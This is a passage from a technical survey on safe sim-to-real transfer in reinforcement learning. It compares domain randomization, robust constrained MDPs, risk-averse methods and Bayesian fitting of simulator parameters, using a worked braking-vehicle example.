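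It remains to find a good base policy. When the simulators are well separated, it works by elimination:

1. Pick two of the remaining candidates and find the state and action where their predictions differ most.
2. Travel to that state. The right route depends on which simulator is the true one, so try each candidate's best route in turn, for 2D steps each. The true candidate's route arrives with probability at least one half.
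3. Take the action, and repeat from step 2 until there are enough observations to discard the less likely candidate.
4. When one candidate remains, follow its optimal policy to the end of the episode.

The time spent on steps 1 to 3 grows only logarithmically with H, and so does the loss.

If some simulators are nearly alike, the policy may never tell them apart. The base policy then acts as if the most rewarding candidate were the true one, and drops that candidate when the observed transitions differ from its predictions by more than chance would explain. Acting on a wrong candidate either earns about the expected reward, in which case the error is harmless, or leads to transitions that rule the candidate out. This is a standard strategy for learning in an unknown system, and its loss is of order D·√(NH·log(NH)). Multiplying by N gives the √H bound above.

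### Why the bound does not carry over to a safety budget

The theorems bound reward and include no safety constraint. Their proof fails if an averaged constraint is added, because it requires that no simulator's gap be negative. A policy that exceeds the budget in one simulator can earn more there than the best safe policy, which makes the gap negative. In the last row of the table, for example, the vehicle drives at 14.5 m/s on the grippiest floor, where the best safe speed is 12.5 m/s. The extra reward can offset a shortfall on another floor, so a small average gap no longer limits the gap on each floor.

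A policy with a small reward gap can also commit serious violations while it is still identifying the system. Ignoring constants, a loss of √H over 10,000 steps is 100 steps' worth of reward, or 1% of the total. If the robot spent those 100 steps in collision, at a cost of 1 each, it would far exceed a budget of d = 5. The braking vehicle has the same problem on its first stop, when the policy has no information beyond μ. If the averaged constraint covers all the stops in a long episode together, later stops can offset a violation on the first. The best first speed is then about 10.4 m/s, which needs 13.9 m to stop at f = 0.4. The elimination procedure is no safer, since it goes to whichever state and action is most informative without checking whether the test is dangerous.

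The assumption about travel between states is the most serious limitation. Chen and colleagues call it natural and give the example of a mechanical arm, which can always move back to an earlier position. To show that the assumption is necessary, they describe a system whose first state offers N actions. In each simulator, a different action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the others lead to states that give no reward. The policy cannot return from any of these states. It observes nothing beforehand that would help it choose, so with ten simulators it chooses wrongly 90% of the time and then receives no reward.

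Many safety constraints exist to prevent this kind of mistake. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a controller to swing up a pendulum attached to a motorized cart, at first without randomization. On the real machine, this first version switched the motor voltage so violently that it broke a plastic wheel within about two seconds, although the swing-up had seemed to be working until then. The equations in their simulator describe a cart whose wheels cannot break. A simulator can satisfy the travel assumption by leaving out damage, but then the real system is not one of the simulators, so the other assumption fails.

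Even when no action is irreversible, a policy may never take the action that would reveal which simulator it is in. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 per step in every simulator. The second gives between 0 and 0.25 in all simulators but one, where it gives 1. When there are more than four times as many simulators as steps, trying the second action once loses more reward on average than the chance of finding that one simulator adds. The optimal policy therefore never tries the second action, and in that simulator it gets 0.5 less than it could at every step. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point in practical terms, that a range containing the true value helps little if the distribution puts almost no probability near it.

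### Memory and constraints together

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) comes closest to extending the argument to constraints. Its method learns over a series of runs on the real system, so it isn't zero-shot transfer, but it must be safe from the first run. In simulation, the method builds a set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for almost any system drawn from μ. It also finds one policy that meets the constraint with some margin in every simulator.

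On the real system, the method starts with the safe policy and selects the candidate with the highest predicted reward. It mixes the two by choosing one at random before each run, with the candidate's probability starting at zero. If the measured rewards and costs don't match the predictions, the method discards the candidate and tries the next. If they match, it raises the candidate's probability until the candidate is used in almost every run. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture used along the way is feasible. They also prove that no method can use substantially fewer real samples in the worst case.

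A mixture is feasible here if its expected cost, averaged over the coin toss as well, is within the budget. Suppose the safe policy drives at 8 m/s and the candidate, intended for grippy floors, drives at 12.5 m/s. At f = 0.4 they need 8.2 m and 20 m to stop. A mixture that uses the candidate in 15% of runs averages just under the 10 m limit, so it is feasible even though about one run in seven needs twice that distance. The algorithm raises the candidate's weight carefully and would soon detect the mismatch, but its guarantee does not apply to single runs.

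The theorem also requires that the real system be drawn from μ and that some policy be safe everywhere with a margin. Vehicles that must keep up with fast traffic may have no such policy. Wide ranges also require many real samples. With a uniform distribution over k parameters, the number of samples grows as (1/ε)^(k+2) for accuracy ε, and Ni and Kamgarpour say that training in simulation then offers little benefit. Their experiment used a 7-by-7 grid.

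Another approach trains the memory policy under the constraint. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) train a policy over sequences of episodes and require the expected cost of each episode, including the early ones, to stay within the budget. Low costs in late episodes therefore cannot offset a high cost in the first, the way they do in the braking example. In one test, the policy crosses a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles that it cannot see, so it has to learn their positions from the costs it incurs. Most obstacles were near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. The cost per episode fell as the history grew, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. Moeini and colleagues prove that any policy their training procedure converges to satisfies the constraints of the training problem, but they prove nothing about the cost on a system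 unlike those in training.

This safety may reduce the return. In the same kind of grid, with a budget near 1, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a return below 10 for the method of Moeini and colleagues and above 40 for its own, which also kept to the budget. A competing method that adapts by updating its parameters often exceeded the budget, with an average cost of around 6 against a budget of 1.

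### Widening the range automatically

Even if wide ranges are good for a policy with memory, the engineer still has to decide how wide to make them. Akkaya and colleagues automated this choice with automatic domain randomization. Training begins with little variation, and a parameter's range grows when the policy performs well at the edge of that range, so the simulations get harder as the policy improves. The method tests each parameter separately and needs a lot of data from the edges of the ranges. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) reports that collecting this data took up half of the training time in the original implementation.

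Tiboni and colleagues avoid the separate tests. Their method widens the training distribution, maximizing its entropy while keeping the policy's success rate above a chosen level. It estimates the success rate under a slightly wider distribution by reweighting runs already collected in training. A limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence keeps each step small. If the success rate drops too far, the method moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success. A policy trained this way pushed a box with a real robot arm without knowing the box's weight or centre of mass.

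If an engineer defined success as staying within the cost budget, the target would resemble the probabilistic requirement from the first section, except that the range would depend on what the policy can handle. Take a vehicle that must drive at 10 m/s and stop within 10 m, which it can do if f is at least 0.51. Starting at f = 0.8 and widening a uniform range downwards with a 90% success target, the method would stop at about f = 0.48. If the real floor has f = 0.4, the final range leaves it out because the vehicle cannot stop there in time. A wide final range therefore shows that the policy can handle a wide range of friction, but it is no evidence about the real floor.

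Randomizing too widely measurably hurts performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s with the tuned ranges, 0.27 m/s with wider ones and 0.35 m/s with narrower ones, so narrowing the ranges did more harm than widening them. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), narrow randomization often improved transfer, while broader ranges reduced performance for several combinations of algorithm and task.

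Xu and Tran got a similar result when they tried several randomized controllers on their real cart, after adding a filter to smooth the voltage. The only controller that worked was trained with three motor parameters varied by 5%. Controllers trained with a 10% variation in four parameters, or in all of them, failed. Xu and Tran say their tests were limited, and the training schedules also differed, so the width of randomization may not fully explain the result.

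### Whether training finds the best policy

The theorems of Chen and colleagues assume a perfect solver. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that finding the optimal policy for a latent Markov decision process is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Computer scientists expect no efficient general algorithm for problems this hard. Storing the policy can also take an exponential amount of space. Ordinary training can fall well short of a perfect solver. For example, the runner that Vinitsky and colleagues trained with randomization scored worse on its own training range than a policy trained without it.

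More theory exists for linear systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that a policy trained on such simulators can compete with the best policy for the real system, but their result is for adversarial training, not plain randomization.

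In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) proved that plain randomization can find the best controller in a linear setting. The cost at each time step is quadratic in the state and action, and the policy is a fixed matrix K that multiplies the current state to give the action. The algorithm looks for the K with the lowest average cost over a distribution of systems. At each iteration, it draws a new batch of systems, averages the gradients of their costs and adjusts K. With large enough batches, the distance from the optimal cost shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration until it reaches the chosen accuracy. This isn't obvious, because the problem isn't convex and gradient descent could in principle get stuck. For the same computation, drawing new systems each time gave better controllers than reusing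 a fixed sample.

The theorem applies only to very narrow randomization. The matrices describing any two systems in the range may differ by at most 1/50,000 divided by the sixth power of the optimal cost and by another factor that is at least 1. The optimal cost is also at least 1 here, so the permitted difference never exceeds 0.00002. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, let the mass of each arm segment vary by a factor of 16. The algorithm also needs a starting controller that stabilizes every system in the range, and the controller has no memory.

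Nguyen-Le and Matni impose no safety budget, but their setting has a built-in protection against instability. If K fails to stabilize a system, the cost there is infinite, so a finite average cost means that K stabilizes essentially every system in the range. A collision or an overshoot usually has a finite cost, which low costs on other systems can offset in the average.

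## The case for optimizing against the worst simulator

An average lets a low cost on one system pay for a high cost on another. The robust approach removes that trade. It requires the policy to stay within its budget on every system that the engineer cannot rule out:

max over p in 𝒫 of C(π, p) ≤ d

Here 𝒫 is a set of possible dynamics and C(π, p) is the expected total cost of π under the dynamics p. If the real dynamics p* belong to 𝒫, the real cost is at most d. This bound holds regardless of how smoothly cost varies, and it applies to one machine on one floor. The engineer only has to decide which friction values are possible, not how probable each one is.

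The same reasoning works for a set estimated from data. Suppose a statistical procedure produces a set that contains p* with 95% probability. A policy that meets the constraint throughout that set then meets it on the real system with at least 95% probability, even though the engineer used the same data to choose the policy, because the guarantee can fail only when p* lies outside the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* includes the version of this result for return as an exercise.

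Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* that optimizing average performance can be unacceptable when safety or regulation requires good performance in conditions that carry little weight in the average.

### The robust Markov decision process

Much of the modern theory goes back to papers that Garud Iyengar, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published in 2005. A robust Markov decision process judges each policy by its worst dynamics:

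maximize over π the minimum over p in 𝒫 of J(π, p)

Researchers often describe the minimum as the choice of an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then picks the dynamics under which it performs worst. In the basic version, the adversary chooses a next-state distribution for each state-action pair (s, a) from that pair's own set 𝒫(s, a), and any combination of choices is allowed. This property is called rectangularity because a rectangle likewise contains every combination of an x-coordinate from one interval and a y-coordinate from another.

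Rectangularity leads to a simple equation for v(s), the best return that a policy can guarantee from state s:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·[r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′)]

The sum runs over next states s′. Without the inner minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. We can solve the robust version by starting with any guess for v and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 44 rounds are enough to reduce it to 1% of its initial size. The best policy then takes the maximizing action in each state and needs no memory or randomness.

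*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies worst-case optimization to planning with an approximate model whose error at each state and action has a known bound. The policy's robust value is then a lower bound on its true value.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* includes a proof based on a network of states in which only the starting state pays a reward. The adversary lowers the total reward by delaying each return to that state for as long as possible. The best route for this visits every other state exactly once before returning, and deciding whether a network has such a route is a classic NP-hard problem.

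### How the set differs from a randomization range

Domain randomization usually fixes one ξ for a whole episode, whereas a rectangular set lets the dynamics change at every state and action. The robust policy must therefore guard against sequences that no single simulator produces, such as a wind that changes direction whenever the robot does, so that it is always a headwind. This can make the policy much more cautious than the range of ξ requires. In the braking example, f = 0.4 is the worst friction at every moment of the stop, so the permitted speed is still 8.86 m/s.

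The larger loss is that the policy can no longer benefit from memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which the policy repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the policy does not know which is which. If the rewarded action never changes, the policy can pick at random once and use the result to choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees an expected return of 4.29, compared with 4.74 for a policy that knew the rewarded action from the start. If the adversary may change the rewarded action before each choice, earlier results don't help with later choices, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

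A vehicle planned this way gains nothing by identifying its floor, since the next stop may be on a different one. It drives at 8.86 m/s everywhere, while the vehicle in the previous section that knew its floor averaged 10.80 m/s without ever exceeding the limit.

Iyengar knew that a system is often better described as having fixed but unknown dynamics than changing ones. The reason for assuming changing dynamics anyway, quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), is that finding the best policy against a fixed adversary is NP-hard. The return guaranteed against changing dynamics is also a lower bound on the return guaranteed against fixed ones, so the simplification is conservative.

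Researchers have looked for sets between these extremes. In an r-rectangular set, every transition is a mixture of r shared components, and the adversary can alter only those components. If one component represents slipping, it changes in the same way wherever the vehicle can slip. These sets remain tractable and are less pessimistic than sets that let the adversary alter each transition separately.

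Robust sets can also contain transition distributions that no setting of ξ reproduces, whereas a randomization range cannot. A common choice for 𝒫(s, a) is the set of all distributions within a stated distance of an estimated one. This covers effects that nobody modelled, as long as they change the next-state probabilities by no more than that distance.

### When reward and cost have different worst cases

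With a budget, the problem becomes a robust constrained Markov decision process:

maximize over π the minimum over p in 𝒫 of J(π, p), subject to max over p in 𝒫 of C(π, p) ≤ d

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses this formulation and allows several constraints, each judged under its own worst dynamics. These dynamics can differ from one constraint to another and from the worst dynamics for the reward.

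Suppose the braking vehicle's policy sets a throttle u instead of a speed, and the vehicle settles at speed u/k, where k is a drag factor between 0.8 and 1.2. High drag is worst for arriving because it slows the vehicle. Low drag and a slippery floor are worst for stopping. To stop within 10 m at f = 0.4, the vehicle must not exceed 8.86 m/s even when k = 0.8, so u can be at most 7.09 m/s. With k = 1.2, the same throttle gives only 5.91 m/s, and the vehicle stops in 4.4 m or less. In the robust problem, the policy's worst-case speed is therefore 5.91 m/s and its worst-case stopping distance is 10 m, although no single vehicle in the set has both.

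The clash is harmless in this example because more throttle means more speed at any drag, so the best policy uses as much throttle as the constraint allows. In general, though, the clash makes the problem much harder to solve. The usual method for constrained problems subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises the multiplier λ while the policy is over budget. With one simulator, the result is just another reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize. With several, J may come from one simulator and C from another, and then J − λC is not the return in any single system.

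Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, show how this can stop training. Their example has two actions and two possible dynamics, and its objective is a cost to be minimized. At a policy that always takes the second action, a small shift towards the first lowers the objective under one of the dynamics and raises the constraint cost under the other. The two slopes cancel, so gradient descent, which changes the policy in small downhill steps, gets stuck there, although always taking the first action would be better. A slight change to the example turns this policy into a true local minimum.

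Such traps provably exist for every discount factor γ. If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible total discounted cost is 1/(1 − γ). The combined objective at a trap can exceed its minimum by 3γ/16 of that total, which is about 17% of it at γ = 0.9.

Dynamic programming, the state-by-state method behind the Bellman equation, does not help either, because under a budget the best action in one state can depend on how much cost the policy may incur in others.

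### The epigraph method

Kitamura and colleagues avoid adding the two slopes. For a policy π, let F(π) be the worst-case objective cost and G(π) the worst-case constraint cost minus the budget. Their method, which takes its name from the epigraph form of an optimization problem, searches for the lowest achievable target y:

1. Guess a value of y.
2. Score each policy by the larger of its two excesses, Δ(π) = max{F(π) − y, G(π)}. A score of zero or less means that the policy meets both the target and the budget.
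3. Lower the score by gradient descent. At each step, find which excess is larger and follow only its slope.
4. If the score reaches zero or less, try a lower y. If not, try a higher one. Each round halves the interval that can contain the answer.

For the vehicle with uncertain drag, the target is a guaranteed speed. A target of 6 m/s needs a throttle of 7.2, but at low drag that throttle gives 9 m/s and a stopping distance of 10.3 m, which is too long, so no throttle meets both requirements. A target of 5.8 m/s is achievable, with a worst-case stopping distance of 9.6 m. Further rounds converge on 5.91 m/s.

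The reformulation is correct because the lowest achievable y is the optimum of the original problem. The weak point is step 3. Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed to prove that descent on Δ could not get trapped, which would have made this the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained problem. They have since reported in an erratum that the proof relies on a false identity and the guarantee is incorrect.

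*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states and two possible dynamics. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the other has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Every small change to the higher-cost policy raises the cost under at least one of the dynamics, so descent that starts at that policy and takes small steps stays near it. Following one slope at a time therefore keeps the slopes from cancelling, but descent can still get stuck at a poor policy.

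They also prove that no efficient algorithm can replace the lost guarantee in general unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even when the set of dynamics is finite. For robust constrained problems, just deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard, even if the transitions are rectangular.

Descent works if each policy has only one worst-case transition model, but a robust constrained problem tends to violate this condition at its solution. When the budget is binding, the two excesses are equal at the solution, and if they come from different transition models, both models are worst cases. A penalty on the adversary's choices can make the worst case unique, but the policy is then optimal for a modified problem.

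These results are a bigger problem for optimality than for safety. With a finite set of simulators, anyone can compute a finished policy's worst-case cost by evaluating it in each one, which is easy when there are few enough states to list. An algorithm that gets stuck may still return a slow policy, or report failure when a safe policy exists, but this check can prevent an unsafe policy from being reported as safe. In the original experiments, on small, randomly generated problems with five constraints, the epigraph method quickly found policies that met the constraints at a low objective cost in all three settings tested. The multiplier method failed to find such policies in some of them.

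### Training on the bad cases without a full adversary

A finite problem whose states can be listed is very different from a robot controlled by a neural network. Robust methods for safe learning come with proofs, but As and colleagues object that they are difficult to scale. The worst dynamics change whenever the policy changes, so training has to keep finding them again. Developers do this by training a second network as the adversary or by running many simulators. Queeney and Benosman add that an adversary that interferes with the controls can be dangerous if some of the training data comes from a real machine.

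*EPOpt* (2016) takes an intermediate approach. It samples simulators from μ, runs the policy in them and trains on the worst fraction of runs. This approximates the conditional value at risk discussed earlier, and it needs no trained adversary because it selects the bad runs by sorting the results. If the fraction is a tenth, however, only five runs in a batch of 50 are used for training. A single run can also go badly because of an unlucky gust in an easy simulator, so sorting single runs doesn't separate randomness within a system from uncertainty about the system. To keep cost within a budget, one would have to sort by cost as well as by reward, because the runs with the highest cost may not have the lowest reward.

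Queeney and Benosman build the same caution into the Bellman equation in their method, RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty). Let Q(s, a) be the cost to expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. RAMU computes it from

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · ρ( E[Q(s′, a′)] )

The inner average E is over the next state s′ and next action a′ under one transition model p. The risk measure ρ summarizes these averages over models p drawn from a distribution μ(s, a), giving more weight to models with higher average costs. The equation therefore applies risk aversion only to uncertainty about which model is correct, not to randomness within a model. If ρ is a plain average, the equation gives the cost under randomization with the model redrawn at every step, and if ρ is the maximum, it gives the robust cost. In the matching equation for rewards, ρ gives more weight to models with low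 returns.

By their theorem, mentioned earlier, solving the constrained problem with these quantities is the same as solving

maximize over π the minimum over ν in U⁺ of E_ν[J(π, p)], subject to max over ν in U of E_ν[C(π, p)] ≤ d

where ν is a distribution over models p, and U⁺ and U are ambiguity sets whose size and shape depend on ρ. The proof replaces ρ with the equivalent worst average over reweighted distributions, which turns each RAMU equation into the Bellman equation of a distributionally robust problem. Each equation has only one solution, so the costs and returns must agree. The theorem guarantees robustness without requiring the training code to search for the worst distribution.

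In the implementation, all the data comes from one training environment. The other models are distortions of it, produced in four steps:

1. Record a transition from s to s′.
2. Make five altered copies of s′. In each copy, stretch or shrink the change in every coordinate by a random amount of up to 20%.
3. Estimate the future cost from each altered state and sort the five estimates.
4. Take a weighted average that favours the high costs.

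The risk measure used in the experiments gives the copies weights of about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, ordered from highest cost to lowest. The remaining updates are the same as in an ordinary safe-learning algorithm.

Applying ρ at every step assumes rectangularity, which in the braking example means redrawing friction at every step. Redrawing weakened the averaged constraint, but it hardly affects CVaR. When CVaR over the worst tenth is applied at every step, the calculation uses the average friction of the slipperiest tenth each time, f = 0.42, and permits a speed of 9.08 m/s. Applying CVaR once to the whole stop permits 9.07 m/s.

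The theorem's ambiguity sets contain only reweightings of the assumed models. If the vehicle trains at f = 0.5, changes of up to 20% in its loss of speed correspond to friction between 0.4 and 0.6. No choice of ρ adds a floor with f = 0.3. The distortions also multiply changes that the training environment already produces, so if the vehicle never slides sideways there, its sideways movement remains zero after distortion. Queeney and Benosman state that the robustness depends on the user's choice of μ and ρ.

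### Simulators in which no policy can succeed

Making the set of simulators very large may make the worst case impossible to solve. Lanier and colleagues describe a cart that must balance a pole while an adversary pushes it. If the adversary is allowed to push hard enough to make balancing impossible, it always will. The policy then trains only on attempts that are bound to fail, and learns nothing useful about the pushes it could resist.

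Optimizing against the worst simulator can make a robot too cautious. In one example game, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, and the right-hand cabinet is locked. The robot cannot see the bowl, so it must decide whether to try to fetch it, and it is penalized if it fails. The adversary favours the locked cabinet, so the robot often does best by not trying. Not trying is a mistake if the bowl is always in an unlocked cabinet in real use.

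Their remedy, feasible adversarial training, defines a simulator as feasible if some policy can earn a return of at least λ in it, and gives the adversary a large penalty for choosing an infeasible one. In the cabinet game, this leaves the adversary with the two unlocked cabinets, and the robot learns to try every time. Nobody has to list the impossible cases in advance, but the method needs extra training to estimate the best achievable return in each simulator the adversary proposes. In a grid world and three simulated control tasks, it achieved a higher worst-case return over feasible simulators than standard adversarial training or domain randomization.

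Lanier and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out infeasible simulators. The engineer may know that the real system is feasible, or may not care what the policy does where the task is impossible. The second reason is poor when there is a safety constraint. In the earlier vehicle example, the task is to drive at 10 m/s and be able to stop within 10 m, which requires f to be at least 0.51. Floors with f = 0.4 are therefore infeasible, and a method that ignores them would let the vehicle drive at 10 m/s. If the real floor has f = 0.4, the vehicle needs 12.7 m to stop.

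The vehicle can still be safe on that floor by staying parked. It would make more sense to drop infeasible simulators from the reward objective but keep them in the constraint, so that the policy is allowed to fail at the task as long as it stays within its cost budget. To be useful, such a vehicle has to measure its floor before it sets off, because otherwise it must stay parked on every floor.

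In some tasks, every action is also dangerous in at least one simulator. For example, an aircraft already in flight cannot avoid risk by staying parked. The worst-case constraint then has no solution, and the engineer has to narrow the set of simulators, raise the budget or accept a stated risk, as Schnitzer and colleagues propose.

### The edge of the set

The guarantee does not cover systems outside the set. The table shows the braking vehicle with three sets and with the averaged constraint from earlier.

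| Constraint, with d = 10 m | Permitted speed | Stop at f = 0.4 | Stop at f = 0.3 | Stop at f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, f from 0.4 to 0.8 | 10.64 m/s | 14.4 m | 19.2 m | 28.9 m |
| Worst case, f at least 0.4 | 8.86 m/s | 10.0 m | 13.3 m | 20.0 m |
| Worst case, f at least 0.3 | 7.67 m/s | 7.5 m | 10.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Worst case, f at least 0.2 | 6.26 m/s | 5.0 m | 6.7 m | 10.0 m |

The robust vehicle stops sooner than the averaged one on floors that neither set of requirements covers, because caution about slippery floors also helps on slipperier ones. That caution does not help with a different kind of problem, such as a brake delay that the simulator leaves out, except by making the vehicle drive slowly.

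Enlarging the set protects the vehicle on more slippery floors but slows it down on all of them. Each reduction of 0.1 in the lowest friction lowers its speed by more than 1 m/s, even on floors with good grip. The robust approach requires the engineer to choose the lowest friction but provides no way to check whether the real floor is more slippery than that.

Work on transfer learning extends the idea to a policy that continues to learn after it leaves the simulator. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) train an agent in a controlled environment where safety violations do no harm, and then move it to one where they do. Earlier methods kept the transfer safe only if the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same. Zubia and colleagues first make the agent robust in the controlled environment, and prove that the transfer is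 then safe under an assumption they call mild. In their experiments, the policies remained safe after the dynamics changed.

*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia et al., 2024) describes one way to provide this robustness. A policy called the guide trains while disturbances alter its actions. The guide then teaches a second policy, the student, in the target environment, whose dynamics are unknown.

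Disturbing actions indirectly changes the dynamics and, unlike reweighting, can imitate floors that the simulator does not contain. If a disturbance weakens the brakes by 40%, a vehicle on a floor with f = 0.5 slows down as if f were 0.3. But disturbances cannot imitate an effect that none of the actions can produce. A vehicle that can only accelerate and brake in a straight line will not learn about sideways skids from disturbances to its throttle and brakes.

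## The case for fitting the distribution to real data

A few test stops on the real floor would give the engineer some evidence about the lowest friction, which the robust approach takes as given. In the Bayesian reading, μ represents the engineer's beliefs about one real system, so measurements should change μ, and the policy should train on the updated distribution. An engineer who ignores the measurements gets a policy that is cautious about floors the data have ruled out, or too fast for a floor the data show to be likely.

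### From a prior to a posterior

Bayes' rule turns the original distribution, called the prior, into an updated one, called the posterior:

p(ξ | data) ∝ p(data | ξ) · μ(ξ)

The factor p(data | ξ), the likelihood, is the probability that a simulator with parameters ξ would produce the measurements, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The engineer can then require that

P( C(π, ξ) ≤ d | data ) ≥ 1 − δ

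This is the probabilistic requirement from the first section with the posterior in place of μ. Given the engineer's measurements, the real system exceeds its budget with probability at most δ. If the engineer repeats the procedure for many robots whose parameters actually follow μ, and the simulator is otherwise correct, then on average at most a fraction δ of the finished policies break the constraint.

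Most published methods use the posterior differently. They run ordinary domain randomization with the posterior as the training distribution, which for a cost budget means an average:

E[ C(π, ξ) | data ] ≤ d

Data affects the two constraints differently. For the vehicle that must stop within 10 m, the prior on friction f is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8. If the real floor has f = 0.6, a few test stops leave a roughly normal posterior with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.03. Nine times as many tests reduce the standard deviation to 0.01.

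| Distribution of f | Speed, 95% probability constraint | Speed, averaged constraint | Chance of exceeding 10 m at the averaged speed | Distance exceeded with 5% probability at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.08 m/s | 10.64 m/s | 44% | 13.7 m |
| Posterior, few tests | 10.39 m/s | 10.84 m/s | 48% | 10.9 m |
| Posterior, many tests | 10.70 m/s | 10.85 m/s | 49% | 10.3 m |

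Under the probability constraint, more data let the vehicle drive faster at the same level of risk. Under the averaged constraint, the chance of a violation rises towards one half as the data accumulate, because a narrow posterior sets the speed at the limit for the middle of the distribution, and the real floor is about as likely to be worse than the middle as better. The violations become small, which may be good enough if the 10 m limit already includes some slack, but not if there is a wall at 10 m.

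Like any other reweighting of μ, the posterior cannot reach outside the randomization range, however much data the engineer collects.

### Computing a posterior from a simulator

A simulator can generate a run for any ξ, but it rarely comes with a formula for the probability of a given run, so engineers cannot compute the likelihood directly. An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, draws many values of ξ, simulates each one and keeps those whose runs resemble the real data. When there are many parameters, or the runs must match the data closely, it rejects almost all of them.

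Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, train a model to go directly from data to posterior:

1. Draw values of ξ, run the simulator with each under a fixed policy, and record the runs.
2. Summarize each run in a few statistics, such as the mean and variance of the changes in state and how those changes line up with the actions.
3. Train a model that takes the statistics as input and outputs a distribution over ξ, in the form of a mixture of normal distributions. Training raises the probability that the output gives to the ξ that produced the run.
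4. Run the same policy on the real system, compute the same statistics and feed them to the model. Its output is the estimated posterior.
5. Train a new policy by domain randomization, drawing ξ from this posterior.

The method needs only the simulator's outputs, so it works with commercial software whose equations are secret. Aljalbout and colleagues say such methods, known as neural posterior estimation, are increasingly common in robotics. They also warn that many settings of ξ can produce the same trajectories, which makes the underlying problem ill-posed and means the posterior may have many separate peaks.

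In one test, BayesSim estimated the mass and length of a pole balanced on a cart. The posterior included more than one combination of the two, because a light, long pole can behave like a heavy, short one. A conventional fit would have returned only one combination. The reported scores imply that the data were informative only about the mass. The posterior density at the true mass was about five times that of the uniform prior, while the density at the true length was almost the same as the prior's.

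Two tasks with a simulated robot arm show when fitting the distribution helps. In the first, the arm pushed a puck to a target and could correct its course as it went, and training on a wide uniform range of friction worked very well. In the second, the arm had one chance to slide the puck to a target out of reach. The policy trained on the wide range did very badly, while the policy trained on the posterior earned higher rewards near the true friction. This fits the earlier argument about memory and its limits, since feedback comes too late to correct an action that the policy cannot undo.

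Ramos and colleagues also generated their "real" data with a simulator, so some setting of ξ always reproduced the target system. They measured reward and set no cost budget. A 95% constraint depends on the tails of the posterior, which a trained model may estimate poorly even when it estimates the centre well.

### Choosing the distribution by real returns

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, object that matching simulated behaviour to real behaviour is only a proxy. The engineer wants a policy that performs well on the real system, so they search for the training distribution that produces one. If φ stands for the settings of that distribution, such as its means and variances, the problem is

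maximize over φ the real return J(π_φ, p*), where π_φ maximizes the average of J(π, ξ) over μ_φ

An outer search proposes distribution parameters φ, ordinary domain randomization trains a policy with them, and a trial on the target system scores the policy. In the experiments, policies were trained in one simulator, DART, and the target system was another, MuJoCo. For a one-legged hopping robot, the search adjusted distributions over nine parameters, and the resulting policies scored 102% higher on average than policies trained with the initial distribution. For a two-legged walker with 15 parameters, the gain was 80%. The gains varied a lot between the five repetitions, with the smallest being 28% for the hopper and 19% for the walker.

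This approach doesn't require any setting of ξ to be correct, because the score comes from the target system. However, every candidate φ needs a newly trained policy and a trial on the real system. To account for a safety budget, an engineer would score real cost as well as return, and some of the trials would exceed the budget. The chosen distribution also no longer represents a belief about the real system, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate the probability of a violation.

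### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Often the engineer already has a log of the real system's behaviour and cannot run new trials. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell analyse this case, offline domain randomization, in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. The log contains N transitions, each a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The method fits a normal distribution over ξ, with settings φ = (mean, covariance), by maximum likelihood:

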